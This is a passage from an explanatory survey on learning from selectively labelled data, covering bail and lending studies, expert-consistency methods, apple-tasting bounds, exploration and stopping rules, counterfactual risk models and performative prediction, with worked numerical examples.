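In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues published the best-known application, a study of bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Judges work in shifts, so for people arrested in the same borough at a similar time, which judge they get is largely a matter of chance. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so failure to appear was the natural outcome to predict.

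The researchers trained a model on released defendants and sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. They then simulated jailing more of the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, starting with those the model rated riskiest, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group. The model prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges did with the same amount of extra jailing. The stricter judges had jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

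In a more ambitious simulation, the model re-ranked every defendant, including those whom judges had jailed. The results suggested that the city could have cut crime substantially without jailing more people, or jailed far fewer without increasing crime. This finding is less reliable than the comparison between groups of judges, because the researchers had to estimate the outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. If judges had good reasons for jailing people that weren't recorded in the files, the simulation underestimates the risk of releasing them.

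Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that judges' private information improved their decisions. They trained a second model to predict a judge's decision from the case file, and the model's decisions were better than those of the real judges. The judges departed from their usual practice for reasons not in the file, such as a defendant's manner in court, and on average these departures made their decisions worse. Because this finding is an average, a judge may occasionally have known something decisive.

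Judges may also have aims that the model ignores. A judge may jail a defendant who is likely to appear in court because of concerns about violence, or release one who is likely to miss court to avoid separating a parent from a child. Both decisions would look like mistakes if judged only by the predicted risk of missing court. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime and the racial make-up of the jail population, and found that the model's gains did not have to come at the expense of either. These checks address the concern only for aims that can be measured in the data, which did not record whether a defendant had a child at home.

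### Extending the line to full acceptance

Contraction starts from the most lenient officer's acceptance rate and estimates results at lower rates. To learn the default rate among all applicants, a lender has to extrapolate to a hypothetical officer who accepts everyone.

On a graph of defaults against acceptance, both as shares of all applicants, one loan officer is at 50% acceptance and 8% default, and the other is at 75% acceptance and 16.5% default. A straight line through these points rises 8.5 percentage points for every 25 points of acceptance, so it reaches 25% at full acceptance, which is the true default rate. The lender gets this estimate without recording the officers' impressions or lending to anyone both officers would refuse.

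A straight line is exact in this example because two default rates are equal. The lenient officer makes 250 more loans than the strict one and has 85 more defaults, a rate of 34%. The 250 applicants whom the lenient officer refuses would also default at 34%, but the lender can't observe that rate.

If the lenient officer had instead accepted everyone who made a good impression and half of the others, there would still be 750 loans, but 150 would default and the line would reach only 22%. This is too low because the line extends the 28% default rate of the extra loans to the people still refused, who would default at 40%. Competent officers tend to cause this error because they accept the worst risks last, which makes the true curve bend upwards, above the straight line.

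A lender with many officers can fit a curve, or give most weight to the officers closest to full acceptance. Larger caseloads also help, because with 1,000 applicants per officer, sampling error alone could move the 25% estimate by about five points either way.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used this extrapolation in 2022 to measure racial discrimination in New York bail decisions. Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, but the gap could reflect discrimination, a difference in risk, or both. Separating these explanations requires knowing the average risk in each group, including defendants who stayed in jail. The researchers estimated this average for each race by extrapolating from the judges' records to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

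For example, once the lender knows that 250 of the 1,000 applicants would default, it can work out that the strict loan officer accepted 32% of future defaulters and 56% of future repayers. Suppose the same officer accepts only 400 of 1,000 applicants from a second group, with an extrapolated default rate of 40%. If the officer had treated that group's 400 defaulters and 600 repayers like those in the first group, 128 + 336 = 464 of them would have got loans. The difference in risk therefore explains 3.6 points of the 10-point gap in acceptance between the groups, and the remaining 6.4 points are unequal treatment of people with the same outcome.

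Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed most of the gap in New York to unequal treatment of this kind. Their definition covers both prejudice and judges' use of race as a guide to risk, and they found evidence of both. The calculation depends on average risk, so any error in extending the line leads directly to an error in the estimate of discrimination.

### Training a classifier on several officers' decisions

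Contraction and the line both evaluate something that already exists. Chen and colleagues wanted to train a new classifier, for which a lender needs the default probability for each kind of file. Their formula, with Z standing for the officer, is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities move together. DY equals 1 for someone who got a loan and defaulted, and 0 for everybody else. With two officers, the formula reduces to the difference in their defaults divided by the difference in their acceptances, both as shares of applicants.

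For the strict and lenient officers, the formula gives 8.5/25, or 34%, but the true rate is 25%. The 34% is the default rate of the extra people the lenient officer accepted, who are riskier than applicants as a whole.

Chen and colleagues give the conditions under which it finds the right number:

- Acceptance is unrelated to the outcome once X and U are both fixed, and there is overlap for every combination of the two.
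- Officers differ in how often they accept people with the same file, chance decides who sees whom among people with that file, and the officer has no link to the recorded label except through the decision and the true outcome.
- Among people with the same file, the size of the difference between officers is unrelated to risk.

The last condition fails in the example. The lenient officer accepts 10 percentage points more of the people who made a good impression than the strict officer does, and 40 points more of the others, who are four times as likely to default. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the other conditions hold, the formula is correct only if this one holds too. They describe the requirements for an exact answer as too strong.

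The table shows the estimates that the formula and the straight line would each give if the strict officer had different colleagues. The true default rate is 25% in every case.

| Second officer accepts (good impression, poor impression) | Loans | Defaults | Formula | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | 750 | 165 | 34% | 25% |
| 90%, 30% | 600 | 105 | 25% | 20.5% |
| 100%, 50% | 750 | 150 | 28% | 22% |
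| 60%, 90% | 750 | 210 | 52% | 34% |

The formula is right when the extra borrowers resemble all applicants, as in the second row, and the line is right when they resemble the people the strict officer refused, as in the first. A lender can't tell from these records which group they resemble. The line seems safer in lending, because an officer who relaxes standards normally approves people a stricter officer would refuse, instead of drawing from all applicants.

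When the conditions hold, Chen and colleagues use the estimates to train a model that weights some mistakes more heavily than others. If the estimated default rate for a file is below 50%, the correct prediction is "will repay", and the weight on a wrong prediction grows with the rate's distance from 50%. A mistake about people with a 25% risk counts five times as much as one about people with a 45% risk. The model learns to avoid the heavily weighted mistakes and may ignore cases near 50%. When the conditions fail, the same training method can use a range for each default rate, obtained by combining the limits that each officer's records place on it.

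### Checking the assumptions

This approach depends on applicants being assigned to officers at random. If applicants learn that one officer is lenient, weaker applicants will ask for that officer. Suppose 60% of the lenient officer's applicants make a poor impression instead of half. The officer then makes 720 loans and has 180 defaults, and the straight line ends at a default rate of about 31%. That is too high even for the lenient officer's own applicants, whose true rate is 28%.

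The usual check is to compare the recorded features of the people each officer meets. Large differences are a warning, but the check would find nothing here because the files are identical. Knowing how people were assigned to officers is better evidence than any such comparison, which is why so much of this research has focused on courts that assign cases by rota.

Officers must also affect the outcome only by saying yes or no. But judges may set bail conditions, and loan officers may set interest rates. If the lenient officer charges a higher interest rate and 15 more borrowers default as a result, the line ends at 28% instead of 25%. Chen and colleagues say the corresponding condition in their list holds automatically, but they assume each person's outcome is fixed before any officer gets involved. That assumption fails when interest rates or bail conditions affect the outcome.

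Consistent ordering is harder to ensure. Attributing the 85 extra defaults to 250 extra borrowers assumes that the lenient officer would accept everyone the strict officer accepts. In the last row of the table, the second officer has the opposite taste and accepts more of the people who made a poor impression. The formula gives 52%, although neither kind of applicant has a default rate above 40%. A lender would recognize an answer below zero or above 100% as an error, but would have no reason to question 52%.

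The bail study gives some reason to doubt that judges rank defendants in the same order, since stricter judges did not jail people in order of predicted risk. The judges might still have shared some other ordering, but we can't check this directly because we never see two judges decide the same defendant's case.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) replaces the assumption of a common ordering with a limit, set by the researcher, on how often two judges could differ over the same defendants. The method then works out which answers remain possible. An officer who accepts 50% of applicants and one who accepts 75% must differ over at least a quarter of them, and they differ over exactly a quarter only if the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one does. The method reaches this minimum when judges rank defendants identically among those who would have the same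 outcomes.

The paper applies the limit to a proposed quota that would make the strictest 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Knowing how the lenient judges' defendants behaved isn't enough to predict the quota's effect, because the strict judges would choose for themselves which additional defendants to release. The lenient judges' records would predict the result if the strict judges chose the same people, but those records are less useful the more the two groups might disagree.

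### Tests for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face the same problem when a patient might be having a heart attack. Only a test shows whether the arteries to the heart are blocked, and doctors test only some patients. In a 2022 analysis of these decisions, Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on tested patients to predict who would test positive.

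The easy half of the question was whether doctors tested too much. They had tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those tests rarely found anything. The results were on file, so this evidence needed no correction for missing labels.

Doctors had also left untested many patients whom the model rated as high-risk. They might have had good reason, since an electrocardiogram or a patient's description of the pain could have persuaded them that the model was wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had evidence that a bank lacks, because an untested patient can still come back to hospital. Many of the high-risk patients whom doctors sent home untested later had heart attacks or died, which makes it unlikely that the doctors had correctly ruled out the danger.

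They then compared shifts, because some teams test more readily than others and patients with chest pain don't time their arrival by who is working. High-risk patients who arrived during a shift that tested a lot were less likely to die afterwards. The shift made no clear difference for low-risk patients. A team that tests more may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of testing. But greater care in general would probably have helped some low-risk patients too.

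### When every expert says no

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers doesn't help with cases on which the experts agree. If no officer lends to anyone with a credit score below 600, even the most lenient officer has no repayment records for those applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a model should learn from the experts' agreement in such cases.

They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which is possible because every case has a decision even when it has no recorded outcome. If this model gives a case less than a 5% chance of being labeled, they add the case to the training data with the experts' decision as its label. The outcome model then trains on both the real outcomes and these added labels. Because every region now has labeled cases, inverse probability weights can correct the remaining bias, provided that the experts had no information missing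 from the data.

On the Allegheny County hotline, this meant adding calls that workers were almost certain to screen out, with the label "no placement". Adding them made little difference to overall performance on the real records, because there were few such calls. The effect was large on the altered records, where the model learned to give those calls low scores. But those records were constructed so that the workers' verdicts on such calls were correct, so the test can't show that real experts are right.

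According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the method neither solves nor worsens the problem of private information, because it never adds to the data any case on which hidden facts lead workers to disagree.

Filling in missing labels from experts' consistent decisions works better for a child-welfare hotline than for a bank. When hotline workers consistently screen out a kind of call, placement is presumably very rare for it, so labelling every such child "no placement" is nearly correct. Loan officers who consistently refuse a kind of applicant may only think the risk is too high to be worth taking. If the default rate is 8% at a credit score of 600 and doubles with every hundred-point drop, an applicant at 550 has a risk of about 11%. A model trained on the officers' decisions would treat that applicant as certain to default. It would make the same decisions as the officers, but its probabilities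 would be useless for setting an interest rate or reconsidering the cutoff.

A hotline's records usually contain one worker's decision per call, so agreement between workers isn't directly visible. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer it. They again predict the workers' decisions and pick out the calls on which the prediction is nearly certain. They then use influence functions, which estimate how much particular training cases affect a prediction, to see whose past decisions influenced it most. If many workers' decisions did, they infer that the workers agree. If only one or two workers' decisions did, the certainty may reflect a personal habit or the unusual calls that come in on a night shift, and the model trains on the recorded outcome instead.

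This version also uses expert agreement where outcomes do exist. The county's deployed model predicted whether a child would go into care, but a child can be at risk in a family that needs help rather than separation. A worker who investigates such a call looks mistaken if placement is the only measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues found calls that workers treated as high risk but models trained on placement did not, and their method was significantly more precise on these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues had largely treated a gap between the experts and the model as evidence against the experts. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the same kind of gap as evidence that the model is predicting too narrow an outcome. Which reading is right depends on what the experts were trying to achieve, which isn't in the records.

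In intensive care, experts can give their opinions afterwards. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, which relies partly on such opinions, argues that weighting is hard to justify for patients left comatose by a cardiac arrest. Which labels are missing depends on the same judgements the model is supposed to assist, and perhaps on things doctors noticed at the bedside. But experts trained in the same tradition as the doctors who withdrew life support may share their pessimism.

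De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this danger for the hotline as well. Experts can agree because they all make the same mistake or share a prejudice, and this looks the same in the data as expertise. As a partial check, they suggest comparing the agreed verdicts across demographic groups, though a difference would not be conclusive. If every officer at a bank refuses people from one neighbourhood because of an old rumour, the method will label those people as defaulters, and the bank would have to lend to some of them to find out that the rumour was false.

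## From 2019: accepting some cases in order to learn

In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's simulation, a bank explored by approving a few of the applicants its model rejected. Each of these loans costs money, so a lender must decide how many to make and when to stop.

### Tasting apples

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes the oldest version of the problem. A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one. But the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it, so it never finds out which discards were mistakes. A lender is in the same position, because it finds out whether applicants would repay only by lending to them.

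The analysis starts from an ordinary learning method that hears the right answer every time. Suppose this method tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones, whatever order the apples come in. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from choosing how often to taste apples that the ordinary method would discard. If the learner follows the method but tastes a fraction p of those apples, the extra tastings include at most pT rotten ones. The learner catches each wrongly discarded good apple with probability p, so it misses about 1/p good apples for each correction, and the method needs at most M₋ corrections. The total is M₊ + pT + M₋/p, which is smallest when p = √(M₋/T).

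For example, with 10,000 apples, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then makes at most about 410 mistakes, compared with 14 for a learner that always receives the correct label.

Helmbold and colleagues also proved that if every ordinary method can be forced into either M₊ rotten tastings or M₋ wrong discards, no apple taster can guarantee fewer than ½ × min(½√(T × M₋), M₊) mistakes on average. Two cases in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) show why this minimum depends on both M₊ and M₋.

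In the first case, exactly one kind of apple is good, out of an endless list of kinds. Suppose the learner gets 100 apples of one kind, then 100 of the next, and so on for 100 kinds, and the good kind comes last. If it tastes the first apple of every kind, it eats 99 rotten ones. If it never tastes, it throws away 100 good ones. Tasting half the kinds at random also leads to about 100 mistakes on average. In the second case, exactly one kind is rotten. The learner can taste everything until it finds the rotten kind, so it makes only one mistake. Learning therefore takes more mistakes when most cases deserve rejection, because the learner has to accept bad cases while searching for the exceptions.

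Raman and colleagues proved that when one of the rules available to the learner is always right, the number of mistakes over T cases either stops growing, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T. The √T rate never occurs when the learner is always told the right answer. Raman and colleagues also settled a question about noisy labels that Helmbold and colleagues had left open. With noise, the learner's mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grow roughly like √T, as long as the set of rules isn't too rich to learn at all.

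Almost all of these methods rely on randomness. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, gave the first widely applicable deterministic method and proved that in the noise-free case it can learn whatever a randomised learner can, though its guarantee is worse by a factor of about √(log T). A lender that can't justify random approvals to its customers could in principle explore by a fixed rule instead.

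In the newest results, the learner chooses the order of the apples. Suppose everyone above some unknown credit score repays and everyone below it defaults. If an adversary picks the order, it can always send an applicant whose score lies between the lowest known repayer and the highest known defaulter, and the lender is wrong about half the time. If the lender picks the order, it can start with the highest score, work down, and stop at the first default. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) proved that when the learner picks the order, the number of mistakes can stay constant, grow slowly at a rate of at most log T, grow as about √T, or grow in proportion to T. Choosing the order does not help much when only one kind of apple is good, and the rate remains about √T.

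A real lender can't stop at the first default, since some good risks default too. But lowering a cutoff gradually from the safe end follows the same logic.

### How a cutoff stays wrong

Lenders don't usually face an adversary. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studied whether a lender eventually finds the best rule if it applies a cutoff and keeps refitting its model to the loans it has made.

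Many learning programs change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. Suppose everyone who scores above 600 would repay, and a cautious lender starts with a cutoff of 700. All its borrowers repay, so the lender sees no mistakes, the program leaves the cutoff at 700, and the next round of loans looks the same. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that if the first rule is too strict and no update ever accepts anyone the previous rule rejected, the lender never reaches the best rule. If each update has a small chance of accepting someone the previous rule rejected, the chance that the lender has reached the best rule after any number of rounds is at most the sum of those small chances.

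The theorem applies less widely than it seems to. Real loan books contain defaults, and a logistic regression also makes predictions for applicants below the cutoff, which may well support lowering it. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated that situation with published figures on FICO scores, the most widely used American credit scores. The simulated bank needed at least 70% of its loans to be repaid. It first lent to everyone above a starting cutoff, fitted a logistic regression to the results, and then approved anyone whose predicted default risk was under 30%.

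With a starting cutoff of 650 or more, the fitted rule was essentially useless. The researchers drew 10,000 scores for each run to rule out small samples as the cause. Milder starting cutoffs led to nearly optimal rules. The harsh cutoffs produced equal approval rates for Black and white applicants, as any rule that accepts everyone or no one does.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance so that the lender can use inverse probability weights to estimate the profit of any other rule. The chance can be small. They show that if a policy accepts everyone the best rule would accept, and everyone else with probability 1/n, its profit approaches the best possible as n grows. In a more practical version, the lender approves all the applicants it expects to be profitable and randomises only among the rest. After each round,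 the program uses the weighted loans to work out which small change to the rule would raise profit most, makes that change, and collects new loans.

This learning takes time. Lee, Padh and colleagues, including Kilbertus, point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) that the randomised rules in the 2019 experiments overtook the cutoff rule only at the fiftieth round. A lender that retrains every quarter would wait more than twelve years for that. The method also assumes that decisions use no private information, although random acceptance can remove the need for this assumption, as in the example of the loan officer's applicants.

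### Twenty-five test loans

The officer accepted 500 of 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 80 of the 500 defaulted. Suppose the lender now makes loans to a random 5% of the 500 rejected applicants. On average, 8.5 of these 25 borrowers default. Each test loan represents 20 rejected applicants, so the 8.5 defaults count as 170. Adding the 80 gives 250, the true number of applicants who would default if all 1,000 received loans.

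The lender needs the 25 to be a random draw, but it needs no instrument, shadow variable, or theory of what the officer sensed in the interviews. If the officer instead picked 25 rejected applicants who had made a good impression, only 2.5 would default on average. The lender would then estimate 80 + 50 = 130 defaults, or 13%, which is further from the truth than the 16% in the officer's own records.

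With only 25 test loans, the estimated default rate among the rejected has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, around a true rate of 34%. The standard error for all 1,000 applicants is about half that, because the rejected make up half of them. If the lender approves this kind of applicant whenever the estimated rate is 20% or less (five or fewer defaults among the test loans), it will approve them by mistake about one time in ten. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 250 test loans from a larger pool of such applicants.

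Even so, the test costs much less than mistakenly approving everyone. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4, so lending is profitable when the default rate is under 20%. The 25 test loans would lose $17.50 on average, while approving all 1,000 applicants based on the 16% figure would lose $250.

### When to stop

Kilbertus and colleagues judge a rule by how well it eventually performs and leave out the lender's losses along the way. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, counts both. Each loan brings an immediate profit or loss, and its outcome also improves later decisions. Future profits count for a little less than present ones, shrinking by a discount factor γ with each applicant considered.

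The simplest case has applicants with identical files, whom a lender must keep accepting or stop accepting. The lender's knowledge consists of the number of loans so far and the number of defaults. Let q be the default rate it estimates from them. With the same $1 and $4 as before, the recursion that Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derived becomes

V = the larger of 0 and (1 − q) − 4q + γ × [ (1 − q) × V(one more repayment) + q × V(one more default) ]

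V is the value of being able to lend to this kind of applicant. The lender should stop when the second expression falls to zero or below, because it then gains nothing by continuing. To calculate V, Wei picks a large number of loans, assumes that the lender knows the default rate exactly once it has made that many, and works backwards from there.

We can work through a version with six loans by hand. With γ = 0.95, earning $1 on every future applicant is worth $20 today. The lender has made three loans, and one defaulted.

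| Loans so far | Defaults | Estimated default rate | Expected profit on the next loan | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 17% | $0.17 | $3.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | $0.00 | $2.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | −$0.25 | $1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | −$0.67 | $0.32 |

The first value is 20 × $0.17, allowing for rounding. Each of the others is calculated from the row above it. For instance, with five loans on file, the lender expects to break even on the next loan and has an 80% chance of being repaid and moving up to the first row, so V = 0.95 × 0.8 × $3.33. After a second default at any point, the lender stops and the value is zero.

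The lender in the bottom row should therefore make a loan on which it expects to lose 67 cents. It has a 40% chance of seeing three repayments in a row and discovering a profitable kind of customer, and if the next borrower defaults, it can stop lending to that kind of customer. Extending the calculation beyond six loans can only raise these values.

Now suppose the lender has made 30 loans to such people and 10 defaulted. The estimated default rate is still 33%, but three more repayments would hardly change it. Even if the next loan revealed the true rate, the future profit from knowing it would average only about 12 cents, which doesn't cover the 67 cents, so the lender should stop making these loans.

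Wei proved that this holds in general. The best rule is a cutoff on the estimated default rate. The cutoff is lenient when the lender has few outcomes and tightens towards the break-even rate as outcomes accumulate. The rule involves no randomness, so applicants with the same file at the same time get the same decision.

This would have helped the type C applicants in the feedback loop, whom the lender dropped after 11 defaults in 50 loans. At their estimated default rate of 22%, the lender would expect to lose 10 cents per loan, so another 100 loans would cost it about $10. A lender that expects a thousand such applicants a year might use a discount factor of 0.999, which would make the chance of finding that the true rate is under 20% worth more than $40.

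But type C could still be unlucky a second time. Under Wei's rule, a lender that stops accepting a type of applicant never starts again. Stopping is the right decision for a lender that discounts the future, even though the lender can be wrong about the applicants. Wei also considers a lender that cares only about its average profit over an endless future. This lender should always accept everyone with some positive probability, since no finite cost of learning affects that average.

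When applicants' files fall into a limited number of kinds, the best policy uses a separate cutoff for each kind. Otherwise, Wei replaces the count of loans with a measure of a model's confidence in its prediction, obtained by refitting the model to random resamples of the data. In tests that included lending and criminal justice data, the policy consistently earned more than its competitors when the kinds of file were limited, without any tuning. In the general case, its advantage was that it depended less on its parameter settings.

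### Choosing whom to test

A lender making 100 test loans can choose the recipients in different ways. Suppose it rejects applicants whose predicted default risk is above 20%, and that of 1,000 rejected applicants, 300 have a predicted risk of 22%, 300 of 30% and 400 of 50%. Under uniform exploration, the lender picks among them at random. Under weighted exploration, it favours people in proportion to their predicted chance of repaying. Under uncertainty-based exploration, it picks only people whose predicted risk could be below the cutoff after allowing for sampling error, which here means the 22% group.

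| | Test loans at 22% | Test loans at 30% | Test loans at 50% | Expected loss if the predictions are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30 | 30 | 40 | $78 |
| Weighted | 36 | 33 | 31 | $67 |
| Uncertainty-based | 100 | 0 | 0 | $10 |

Weighting makes little difference, because even the worst applicants are more than half as likely to repay as the best. Concentrating on the doubtful cases costs far less, and it measures their default rate to within about 4 percentage points instead of 8. However, it relies on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which accounts for small samples but not for selection. If past officers had lent only to the weakest applicants from a safe neighbourhood, and 150 of 500 defaulted, the model would estimate the neighbourhood's default risk at between 26% and 34%. Uncertainty-based exploration would skip that neighbourhood, while uniform exploration would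 soon reveal the error.

Lee and colleagues compared the three designs in a simulated bank that decided on loans over ten quarters. The applicants were artificial, so the researchers knew how each would have repaid and could build in different biases, such as recorded outcomes that made a minority group look riskier than it was. All three designs applied only to applicants who were neither clear acceptances nor clear rejections. The designs produced very similar profits and similar gaps between the groups.

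That result is weak evidence about a lender whose records are heavily biased by its past decisions. In the first quarter, the simulated bank knew the outcome of every applicant, including those it would have rejected, so it started with the representative sample that exploration is supposed to provide.

A fourth method, which made no test loans, did better when the outcomes were biased against the minority group. It trained the model to maximise the profit on actual loans plus the profit the model predicted for people it turned away. With moderate bias, it narrowed the gap between groups without reducing profit, but with no bias it earned less than the other methods. This may be because predicted profit counts towards the total, so training can raise the total by predicting that rejected people would repay. Those higher predictions would help when the records understate how often people repay,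 but would reduce profit when the records are accurate.

### Who pays for the information

The calculations so far include only the lender's money. When a test loan fails, the lender loses a sum it had budgeted for, but the borrower may lose their credit rating and spend years in debt. Eight or nine of the officer's 25 test borrowers default. About 1,300 people defaulted on Monedo's 1,967 random loans, which showed which reject inference methods worked. The officer's other 16 or 17 test borrowers benefit, because they get and repay a loan they would otherwise have been refused. Each test borrower bears the risk and has the chance of benefit, much like the low scorers whom the Army let into flying school.

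In bail decisions, exploration always means releasing someone whom a judge would have held. The defendant benefits, but the risk falls on potential victims of new crimes, who have not agreed to it. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip and say that criminal justice needs a wider debate about the ethics of random decisions. Comparing strict and lenient judges provides some of the same information without releasing anyone just to learn what happens.

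Refusing to explore also harms people, although they are harder to identify. A lender that has rarely served a group has few repayment records for its members, so its predictions about them are less certain, and a cautious lender may prefer applicants it knows more about. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody should be penalised for a model's uncertainty when that uncertainty comes from past exclusion. The missing data harms the people turned away for this reason every year, and the lender's accounts don't record that harm.

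Lee and colleagues warn that randomisation can give two people with the same file different answers, which might breach European non-discrimination law depending on the circumstances, and that customers may think a lottery unfair even where it is legal. More limited exploration partly meets this objection. A lender that approves every applicant it expects to repay, and randomises only among the rest, never turns down a likely repayer just to experiment, provided it has enough money for everyone. Kilbertus and colleagues add that exploration needn't be random, since accepting every nth case also works. That is easier to explain to a regulator, but staff who know the sequence can arrange which case comes nth.

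Lenders could also make the test loans small, which limits the harm to themselves and to borrowers. But they would then learn only how people repay small loans, and someone who can repay $200 may not be able to repay $5,000.

### Agents that choose their own training data

An AI agent can create the same problem for itself. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose pairing two models, named after the psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking. System-1, a fast model that uses little compute, scores possible actions, such as calling a tool, continuing a line of reasoning or attempting a training problem, by how useful it predicts they will be. System-2, which uses much more compute, carries out only the actions that score above a threshold. System-1 then trains on the results of those actions.

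If System-1 wrongly gives an action a low score, System-2 never tries that action, so nothing corrects the score. Wang and colleagues identify this as the selective labels problem and think it is the part of their proposal that most needs theory. They describe the labels as missing not at random, but by Rubin's definition this case is closer to that of the lender with a fixed cutoff, because the score depends only on recorded information.

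Wang and colleagues show that choosing more randomly among actions doesn't help, because the randomness applies only to actions above the threshold, and those below it still have no chance of being executed. They suggest that the agent either sometimes ignore the scores and draw from all possible actions, or execute a fixed share of the suppressed actions as an audit. Both methods give every action a guaranteed minimum chance of execution. These probabilities are known, so the system can correct its training data with inverse probability weights or a doubly robust estimate.

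They leave open how large the minimum should be. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 actions, carries out 1,000 and suppresses 9,000, of which 180 would have been useful. Auditing 1% of the suppressed actions adds 90 executions and finds 1.8 useful ones on average. About one time in six it finds none, and the standard error on the estimate of 180 is about 133. Auditing 5% adds 450 executions and cuts the standard error to 58. The audit uses up some of the savings that justify the fast model, and it has to continue because the usefulness of an action changes as System-2 improves.

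An audit that gives every suppressed action a minimum chance of running will sometimes run harmful ones, such as a command that System-1 suppressed because it might delete a customer's files. The developer can test such commands on a copy of the files, or exempt them from the audit and accept that the agent will have no outcome data for them.

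## From 2020: when the decision changes the outcome

A test loan shows whether a rejected applicant repays on the terms the lender offered. If the lender charges risky applicants 25% interest, some who would have repaid at 10% will default. Whether these applicants would default therefore depends on the terms of the loan.

The remedies so far assume that each case has one fixed outcome, so they can fail when the decision changes the outcome. They can also fail when the decision prevents the outcome from happening, as when doctors end life support for a patient who might have woken up.

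### One outcome for each decision

Statisticians handle this by giving each case a separate outcome for each possible decision, called its potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the case is accepted and Y(0) for the outcome if it is rejected. The records can show only one of the two for each case. In lending, the outcome of interest is Y(1), since nobody can default on a loan they never received. In other settings, both outcomes are defined and can differ.

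Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied a child welfare hotline, with a new report on the same family within six months as the outcome. The hotline records this for every call, investigated or not, so the file has no blanks. But an investigation can prevent a second report. Suppose there are two types of call:

| | Type A | Type B |
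|---|---|---|
| Reported again if nobody investigates | 40% | 20% |
| Reported again after an investigation | 10% | 20% |
| Share that workers investigate | 80% | 20% |
| Reported again, according to the records | 16% | 20% |

A model trained on these records rates type B as riskier. Its prediction is correct if the county keeps investigating as before, but a worker deciding whether to investigate needs to know what will happen without an investigation. In that case, type A is twice as risky as type B. If the county followed the model and stopped investigating type A calls, repeat reports would rise from 16% to 40%.

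Coston and colleagues instead train the model on calls that nobody investigated, which gives the correct 40% and 20%. As with weighting, this requires Y(0) to be missing at random, with overlap. It also assumes that investigating one family doesn't affect another family's outcome. That is reasonable for a hotline but less so for a lender, because a loan to one shop may help it take customers from another.

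The corrected model will look bad in an ordinary test, because it predicts 40% for calls with a recorded rate of 16%. Testing it only on uninvestigated calls is also misleading, because workers investigate families with a history of abuse more often, and a model may judge those families better because it has more information on them. Coston and colleagues therefore use a doubly robust estimate that covers all the calls. They also found that adjusting a model to treat groups equally on the recorded outcomes can make it treat them less equally on Y(0).

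### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, if a lender sets interest rates according to predicted risk, each new model changes the outcomes on which the next one trains. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

"Performative Prediction" (2020) distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the population that results from its own use, so retraining on that population gives the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the population that results from using it.

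Their simplest example has one adjustable number, θ. In lending terms, suppose a high-risk lender serves two groups of equal size. If everyone pays the same interest, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second default. The model predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for the first group and 50% minus θ for the second. Because the predictions determine interest rates, each percentage point added to θ raises the first group's default rate by 0.2 points and lowers the second's by the same amount.

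| Round | θ in use | First group defaults | Second group defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 12 | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| 4 | 12.4 | 62.48% | 37.52% |
| Eventually | 12.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Each round's θ is fitted to the previous round's default rates. With a starting gap μ of 10 points and a response ε of 0.2, θ settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 12.5 points. The predictions then match the outcomes exactly, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with them, even though they have raised the first group's default rate by 2.5 points.

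Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

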